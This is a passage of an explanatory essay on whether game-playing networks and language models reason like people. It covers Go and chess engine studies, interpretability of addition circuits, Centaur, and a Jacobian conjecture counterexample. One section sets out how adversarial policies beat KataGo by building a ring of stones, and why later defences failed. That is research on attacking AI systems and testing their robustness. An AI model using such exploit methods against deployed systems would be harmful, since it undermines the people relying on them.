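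The next year Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his exaggerated verdict that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 with the choices of KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's.

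For each move, the researchers compared KataGo's estimate of the player's winning chances after that move with its estimate after the best move. By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move outside a known sequence scored on average 0.61 points below other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which cut the difference to 0.09.

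Go professionals could have improved by memorizing the program's moves. Shin and colleagues found three reasons to doubt that memorization explains all of the improvement. The 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of games have diverged from every earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better right after an opponent departed from the program's recommended sequence, when a memorized line would no longer help.

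Comparing dates can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment makes it much more likely. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe research on Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The trial with the four grandmasters had no such comparison group.

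Newer work complicates the account of what professionals learned. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. They had KataGo predict who would control each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together in its predictions. Their measure, strategic tension, is high when one move can affect several fights at once.

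Tension in professional Go games is higher than it was before AlphaGo and is now close to the level in games by Leela Zero, an open-source program. The rise began around 2008, however, when programs were improving but still well below professional strength, so AlphaGo can't have started it. Professionals have learned to leave more of the board unsettled, as the programs do, but not to handle the resulting positions as well. Their error rates still climb through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the programs' rates seem to stay low.

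### Why chess professionals changed less

In June 2019 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his hero and said it had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Bilalić and colleagues looked for an effect on the quality of play by comparing 11.6 million moves, made by leading players and their opponents from 1985 to 2021, with the choices of Stockfish 16. The top 20 players improved from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, then levelled off and declined at the very end of the period. The arrival of neural-network engines had no significant effect on their play, "at least, not yet".

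Carlsen's remark and this result can both be right, because a player can change style without getting stronger. The study could also have missed some of AlphaZero's influence. It left out the first ten moves of every game, where new opening ideas would appear, and it ended a year after Stockfish added a neural network. DeepMind released only ten of AlphaZero's games in 2017 and another 200 a year later.

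The history of the two games probably matters more. The best commercial chess engine had matched the highest human ratings by 2006, so professionals had trained with superhuman programs for more than a decade before AlphaZero. Go professionals had no program stronger than themselves until AlphaGo, and they had more to learn all at once.

### How much of the machine's knowledge can people reach?

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's additional knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their trial supports a smaller claim, that some of it is probably within the grasp of a world champion. Their method finds only concepts that a few weights in a single layer can express, and they tried a concept on people only if they could first teach it to another version of AlphaZero. The grandmasters were therefore never tested on concepts that are spread across many layers or that take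 a million examples to learn. Even after studying the concepts that passed, the grandmasters missed more than half of the new puzzles.

The Go evidence doesn't depend on that filter, but players still adopt only what they can understand and use, which for most people may not be much. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that chess engines often recommend lines that require a longer run of precise moves than players, especially non-experts, can manage. Better teaching might help. The grandmasters had only lines of moves to study, whereas *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points to newer models that explain their choices in English.

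So the selection objection defeats any claim about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole, but not the narrower claim, which the improvement in Go makes more credible. The gap in strength is still very large. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, at 5,185 Elo and reports that no person has passed 3,900. A player rated 1,285 lower could expect to score about 6 points in 10,000 games. Some of the gap comes from search, which people can't learn to match, and none of these studies separates the effect of search from that of knowledge people have yet to learn.

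## Where do strong game-playing networks fail, and would a person expect it?

A rating averages over many games, so it doesn't show which positions a program gets wrong. Knowing how a network gets difficult positions right helps us judge whether a person would expect its mistakes. A chess network that plays in one calculation, without search, might choose its move purely from how the board looks, for example by favouring any knight move that attacks two pieces. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that one of Leela's networks also looks ahead to later moves.

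### Looking ahead within one calculation

The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues took 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network computes this sequence in advance, the activations for h4 should affect its output before any piece moves there.

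To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the strong network's choice changed but the weaker network's hardly did. They ran the strong network on both versions and copied the activations for one square, in one layer, from the altered run into the original one. In layer 10, copying the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the probability of the winning first move by about the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 percent. Among squares that were neither part of the alteration nor the landing square of either move, even the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

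They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the second move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting the one number in that head that links these two squares to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 percent or more in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later identified more heads of this kind.

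The network's method therefore resembles a human player's more than "one calculation per move" suggests. But the 92 percent figure applies to hard puzzles chosen because the network solves them, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search does.

### Winning moves that the last layer rejects

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They switched off every layer after a given one and passed that layer's activations straight to the policy output, which gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there. Middle layers often favoured the winning move even though the full network did not. The researchers call these positions *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles under the same filters, and 45.6 percent of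 the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

These filters select difficult puzzles, so the ratio overstates how common forgetting is. The researchers' results on a general set of 10,000 puzzles imply that the network forgets roughly 450 of them. The last layer also makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670.

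The look-ahead still works in forgotten puzzles, where a probe can read the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved ones. The winning line usually involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. Using Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, they found that the later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

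They then shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer in a direction that makes the network respond less to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, far more than shifts in random directions would. On the general set, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same shift also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. So part of the gain probably comes from more aggressive play, which suits puzzles, rather than from recovering answers the network had already found.

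People often make the mistake of turning down a sacrifice for something safer, but a player who has seen a forced mate and checked it will play it. It is unclear whether the network ever has anything like that knowledge, because a middle layer can give a move the highest probability without representing that the move wins. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output did rate the position after the right move above the position after the chosen move. But the researchers obtained those ratings by running the network again on each resulting position, which the network does not do when it chooses a move without search.

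A search does make those extra runs, and it corrects nearly all of these mistakes:

| Positions Leela may examine | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles with the right first move | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

The failure therefore occurs when the policy network plays alone, as does BT4's undervaluing of the mate. Anyone who plays against the complete program will rarely see it.

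### A draw that deeper search does not find

In a fortress, by contrast, searching further may not help. Suppose White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a bishop that moves on dark squares, and Black has only a king on a8, in the corner. The pawn must promote on a8, a light square, so the bishop can never drive the king out. If White comes too close, Black has no legal move and the game ends in stalemate, a draw. A player who knows the pattern sees the draw at once.

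A program that only counts pieces gives White +4. Searching 20 moves ahead doesn't change the score, because White still has the bishop and the pawn. Chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but this is usually too far away for the search to reach, and White can postpone it by advancing the pawn. The search finds no danger and no progress, and the program evaluates the lack of progress as a lasting advantage.

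Programmers dealt with familiar cases by adding rules, such as Stockfish's old term for whether an endgame can be won. The Leela developers' transformer recognized a fortress as a draw, which shows that a learned evaluation can also identify fortresses, and the claim that engines cannot understand them is out of date. But one success doesn't establish how often current engines still misjudge fortresses, and unusual ones rarely appear in training games.

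### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The most striking failure is in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

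The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this, a second attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. Understanding this weakness requires one rule of Go: a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it.

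The attacker first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its last liberties and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above the strongest human level. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. The researchers also took five games KataGo had lost, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and allowed it a billion simulations, but it played a losing move in all five.

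Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and a novice among the researchers beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the attacker. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they place every player on one line. On that line, a score of 97.3 percent against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 Elo points above it.

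People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

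### Why a beginner would save the ring

To see whether a group is in danger, a person follows its stones and looks for liberties, which works the same way for a ring as for a line. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin until move 189. They thought that someone who had played for a few months, or even less, might have found the saving move. Capturing the small group inside the ring first is often enough to save the ring.

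KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network evaluates groups by a local method that fails on rings. For example, it might pass a count of liberties from stone to stone. That could work along a line, which has ends, but around a ring it might count the same liberties more than once. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has traced the error in full. However, Wang and colleagues found that a few groups of activations in layer 26 differed sharply between a ring and an almost identical position with a gap in it.

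Beginners may also be safe because they often defend when they don't need to, since they can't tell whether a threat is real. An early version of KataGo had the same habit, and it escaped some attacks that beat later, stronger versions. Still, the saving moves follow from the rule of capture, which every beginner learns on the first day.

### What the defences achieved

Training KataGo against a known attack largely protected it from the original attacker, but not from one that was trained further. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the new version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move.

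Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the fault lay in the convolutional design. In each case they trained a new attacker against the finished defender, which had 65,536 simulations a move:

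| Defence | New attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% | 467% |

The last attacker needed more training than its target, a transformer, only because the transformer had received very little. All three attackers still won by capturing a ring of stones. They varied the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it, and Tseng and colleagues note that a person would find every version about equally easy to stop. The defenders had learned to handle particular rings without learning what they had in common. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

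The defences made attacks harder and worked well against any one fixed attack. But the defender from the nine rounds lost 66 percent of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from, a difference of about 115 Elo points. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a more robust design that combines convolution with a transformer, but Tseng and colleagues report that it too remains vulnerable to some ring positions.

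Changing the network's design did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only opponents that evaluate positions as it does may never face one that exploits a mistake they share. AlphaZero was good evidence about concepts shared by people and machines because it learned without human games, but that way of training may also have left this weakness.

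The strategy apparently still works. In August 2026 Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be stupid and playing chaotic moves, even when they give the program nine stones. 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reports his remarks, has no game records, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

### What a winning record is evidence for

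KataGo plays better than any professional in ordinary games but worse than a beginner in these positions, where it fails to notice that a large group is about to be captured. We can safely assume that a person who beats professionals would notice, because people learn the simple skills first and build the difficult ones on them. A program's record of wins is therefore evidence that it will win again under similar conditions, but not that it has the understanding a person with the same record would have.

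Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* in a given setting if no observer, however well informed, could identify without hindsight the moments when an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably do much better. None of the Go programs they tested meets this standard, even when the person is an amateur.

One reply is that people have systematic blind spots too. Two equal lines look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, even after we have measured them. Nobody concludes that people don't understand length. The comparison with KataGo is also unfair in one respect, because its attacker practised against a frozen copy over a vast number of games, which nobody can do to a person. A similar attack on a human champion might find weaknesses that no one has imagined.

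So a blind spot alone doesn't prove a lack of understanding. But a person who knows about the illusion can check with a ruler, while KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion simulations. People also share illusions, which makes those illusions easier to anticipate. Several Go programs have the same weakness with rings, but people don't, so people had studied KataGo's games for years without discovering it.

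A rare failure need not make a program much weaker overall. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a position that makes a program lose when it would otherwise have had an even chance of winning. Its expected score against an equal opponent falls from 0.5 to 0.4995, which is about a third of an Elo point. Ordinary tests would hardly detect a drop this small, and training that rewards average results would do little to correct the failure.

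Games against the best human players fit this reply. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying beforehand that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. He lost the first game and won the next two, but still doubted that he could beat KataGo consistently with that advantage, according to the Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

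But how often KataGo fails depends on who chooses the positions. Rings of this kind almost never form when both players are trying to play well, but they form in nearly every game against an opponent who has learned to build them. KataGo's average strength is therefore a good guide to how it will do in ordinary games, but a very poor one against such an opponent.

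## Do language models reason as people do?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts from human examples. It first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly written by people, and many models then get further training that rewards correct answers. Any resemblance to human reasoning may come from the text, so it is poor evidence that hard tasks push all learners towards the same concepts. Differences are more informative because they arose despite the human examples.

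The two stages of training also encourage different behaviour. A model first learns to predict what people tend to write, including their mistakes, and is then rewarded for correct answers, whether or not a person would reach them the same way.

Language models, like chess networks, run on hardware very different from nerve cells. They now outperform most people on many tasks and have settled famous open problems in mathematics. Their methods and concepts are harder to compare with ours, and Feynman's own example, arithmetic, is a good place to begin.

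### How a model adds 36 and 59

Feynman was thinking of a computer built to add. A language model runs on chips that add perfectly, but nothing connects their circuits to a sum in the user's message. The model has to learn addition as part of predicting text.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, does this. The researchers used 30 million substitute features, of the kind Lin and colleagues used for BT4, and followed which features drove which others. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths.

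One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. Because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a feature that works like an entry in an addition table gives a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough, since anything from 91 to 99 would have led to the same answer.

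A pupil would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. Claude has also memorised the one-digit sums, but it gets the tens digit from an estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1. Unlike a pocket calculator, though, it represents the approximate size of the answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method, with the carried 1. They traced the 95 in that conversation too and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and it learned the explanations from people who carry. (Chess masters can't always describe their own methods accurately either.)

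The table entry for 6 and 9 becomes active even when no sum is printed, such as when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This is good evidence about one model and one kind of sum. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their diagrams simplify what they found.

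### Addition on a circle

An earlier discovery looked much stranger. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network was trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs. It memorised those first and became able to add the rest much later.

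The researchers found that it had learned trigonometry. It turns each number *a* into an angle, *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn, for a few values of *k*. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines, which amounts to rotating by one angle and then by the other. Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

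score = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The network in their main experiment used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight these equally, 100 + 50 gives the following scores for three of the 113 possible answers:

| Possible answer | Score from *k* = 14 alone | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

With *k* = 14 alone, the network could hardly distinguish 37 from 45, but the other four values separate them. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the frequencies except these five improved its accuracy slightly.

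Full-sized language models seem to do something related. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models adding numbers up to 99 represent each number as a position on a line and positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit and the line gives the rough size, which is similar to Claude's two paths. To check that the models use these positions, the researchers took one number from a sum and copied only its positions into one model's run on a different sum. This moved the output towards the first sum's answer about 86 percent as far as copying all the activations for that number did.

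Other researchers, whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, think that such models rely on a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons instead of one definite procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings alone can produce a different circuit for the same task. Human addition therefore cannot be compared with a single machine method.

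A method can also look alien because researchers examined it with the wrong tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime number uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Earlier analyses had found such networks using every frequency at once, which made their method seem less intelligible than the one they learned for addition, but that apparent complexity came from the analysis. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1, the same as 8 − 7. Slide rules work on the same principle. Nobody adds two numbers in their head by rotating a circle, but mathematicians had known all the mathematics in these methods for centuries.

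### Mistakes that follow the text

Errors can reveal a method that correct answers don't, and some of language models' errors look human. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle, because the literal meaning is absurd. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes models making the same kind of correction. When models decoded a question about whether people were building a bridge "of their owl", they tended to give the last word as "own", which was more plausible but didn't match the coded letters.

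Most of their experiments suggest that language models do not reason as people do. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, commonly used to hide spoilers online, is over 100 times more frequent in internet text than a shift of 12, although the two are equally simple. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

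The same pattern appeared when McCoy and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied how likely the correct answer was as a piece of English, or kept the content fixed and varied the form:

| Task for GPT-4 | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely sentence) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely sentence) |
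| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | 46% (digits) | 17% (words in aLtErNaTiNg capitals) |

Each of these tasks has one correct answer that follows from a rule, so the probability of the text should not matter. McCoy and colleagues had predicted the pattern from how the models learn. A system trained to predict likely text will favour likely text even when it is given a different task.

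McCoy and colleagues did not test whether people would make these mistakes on the same items. They point out that people also read likely sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised, and they expect people to show most of these effects more weakly than the models do. That seems right for the cipher, because a person who can count back 13 letters can also count back 12, but their expectation still has to be tested.

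### What rewarding correct answers changes

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early model trained by reward to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the tasks used to test earlier models. It did much better than those models on the rare versions of the tasks, and on the original tests it scored about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones.

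The old pattern returned when they made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. Sometimes o1 used more reasoning on the less familiar version of a task even though its accuracy hardly differed. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent, but it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the second letters, much as people take longer over an unfamiliar version of a task.

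*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports a similar result for other models. It used a language model to write better instructions for a task. On ciphers, the instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they spelled out what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reward-trained models, including a low-effort version of OpenAI's o3-mini, so those models had not fully mastered the cipher's simple rule.

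Reward training therefore weakened the influence of common text in these models without removing it. McCoy and colleagues think we should expect this from a system that probably had a lot of both kinds of training. The models in these experiments are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Because the reward depends on the answer, it also does nothing to make a model's steps more human. A reward-trained model might make fewer strange mistakes even as its method becomes less like ours.

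### Shared concepts, and a model trained on psychology experiments

There is strong evidence that language models contain human concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active as an intermediate step, though the prompt never mentions Texas. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Anthropic's summary of this work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, adds that English, French and Chinese prompts share some features, so the concepts aren't tied to the words of one language. These findings are unsurprising because the model learned from text about states and capitals.

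It is harder to find out whether a model relates its concepts to each other as people do. Psychologists often test this with an odd-one-out task. Given a tablet, a fox and a vent, most of us would probably pick the fox. If people shown two particular objects usually pick the third, whatever it is, they see those two as similar. Enough of these answers produce a map of which things belong together.

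That task is one of 160 experiments that Binz, Akata and colleagues used to train a model called Centaur (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They started from Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then tested how well it predicted the choices of participants whose data they had left out of the training. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and about 56 percent for Llama without the extra training.

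When Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with specialised models, it predicted people's choices better in all but one experiment, although its lead on the odd-one-out task was among the smallest. It also predicted choices in a familiar experiment with a new cover story, a gambling task with an extra option, and logic problems, a kind of task it had not been trained on. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

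Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what follows from that. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. Suppose somebody chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays out more often for the first 50 choices, and the right one does after that. The player chooses left 55 times, then notices the change and chooses right from then on. Predicting that each choice will repeat the one before it gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but a program that played the game by that rule would never switch machines.

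Centaur had some of this weakness. When Namazova and colleagues had it play such a game, it responded only weakly to the swap and in some runs stayed with the losing machine. Llama without the extra training predicted less well, but its switching was closer to that of a simple mathematical model of learning, which the study used as its standard instead of a group of people. In a second gambling task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on that task and called its behaviour human-like, based on its winnings and overall level of exploration. Both findings can be correct, but checking the effect of remaining choices is the stricter test, because psychologists designed the task to measure that effect.

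In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu trace much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in a person's earlier choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the task altogether, but did worse than specialised models on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks tested.

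Liu and Ding's test doesn't quite establish their conclusion that Centaur does not understand instructions. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the record it was given plainly showed that they were not pressing J every time. It also did better with the true instructions than without them, so it made some use of them.

The most vivid difference is in memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes a report that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues got Centaur to recall up to 256. Centaur's training included digit-span experiments, and it had learned to predict people's answers in them without acquiring the memory limit that produces those answers. Its agreement with people's results had concealed this difference in method. *Not Even Wrong* (2025)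 accordingly describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

Centaur shows that a language model can learn to imitate many human judgements, including judgements of similarity. But it can't show how human an ordinary model's judgements are, because it was trained on millions of human choices. Llama is a better clue because it came close to the specialised models on average without that training, although it was trained on a great deal of what people write about their choices.

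### A counterexample made of familiar parts

Language models have gone beyond existing human mathematics, which we might not expect if they only recombined what people have written. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) records that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The paper also confirms the answer by computer.

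The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and produce equally many new ones using only addition and multiplication. Some maps are reversible near each point but not overall. Squaring is an example if we leave out zero. If *x*² = 4 and we know that *x* is close to 2, then *x* must be 2, but without that hint it could also be −2. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions. The conjecture was that a map must be reversible overall if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Fable's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same point.

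In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao worked out for himself why the counterexample works. Checking the map takes a few lines, but the written-out calculation looks like "a massive miracle" because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel. Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

In his reconstruction, the main idea is multiplying polynomials. Take a linear one and a quadratic one and multiply them to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can come from three such pairs, since the linear factor may be any of the three brackets. The product therefore doesn't determine the factors, and the map is not reversible overall. But if we already know roughly what the factors are, a small change in the cubic can't suddenly exchange one root for another, so the map is reversible nearby. (We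 also have to fix the scale, because doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Tao does this with the resultant, a standard quantity that is zero when the two factors share a root.)

The pairs of factors then form a four-dimensional space with the wrong shape for a counterexample. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it, and one kind of slice turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, as a counterexample requires. He proves this with a calculation in coordinates but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

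Roots, factors, resultants and symmetry are all familiar to mathematicians, but nobody had combined them in this way to work on this problem. AlphaZero's bishop detour was a similar combination of known ideas. We can't conclude from one counterexample that mathematics found by AI generally combines known ideas, and the step that Tao can't fully explain may contain an idea that people lack.

Tao's account is also a human explanation of a finished result. He set out to reduce the number of apparent miracles, so he chose ideas that he and his readers already had. Fable may have started from multiplying polynomials, or manipulated coordinates until the terms cancelled. Either could have led to the same three formulas.

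## How can people predict a machine that does not reason like them?

People often have to decide whether to rely on a machine before they see its answer. If its method is unfamiliar, they can't predict what it will do by imagining how they would do the task themselves.

A weak chess player has this problem with a strong one. Anyone who could predict a stronger player's every move could also play that well, by working out what the stronger player would do and then doing it. Yet the weak player can be almost certain of losing. Suppose a club player rated 1800 meets a grandmaster rated 2800. The grandmaster's expected score is

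1/(1+10^(−1000/400)) = 0.997,

so the club player can expect about 3 points from 1,000 games. Now suppose the club player has an even chance of guessing each of the grandmaster's moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to predict different moves for the two, since for either one he could only look for the best move himself. His belief was a prediction about how their games would end. He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. He could predict that they would arrive without being able to predict the turns, because his friend wanted to get there and knew the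 way.

People can predict the result a machine will reach without predicting its steps, but they need to know its goal and have evidence that it can reach that goal from its current state. For example, someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather.

### Predicting by goals

In *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone who knew the program could work out its reply by following its instructions, which Dennett called the *design stance*. Someone with unlimited patience could instead trace the physical processes inside the machine (the *physical stance*). He thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for a person to predict in either way, so a human opponent's best hope was the *intentional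 stance*, which means treating the computer as if it had goals and information, and asking what the most rational move would be.

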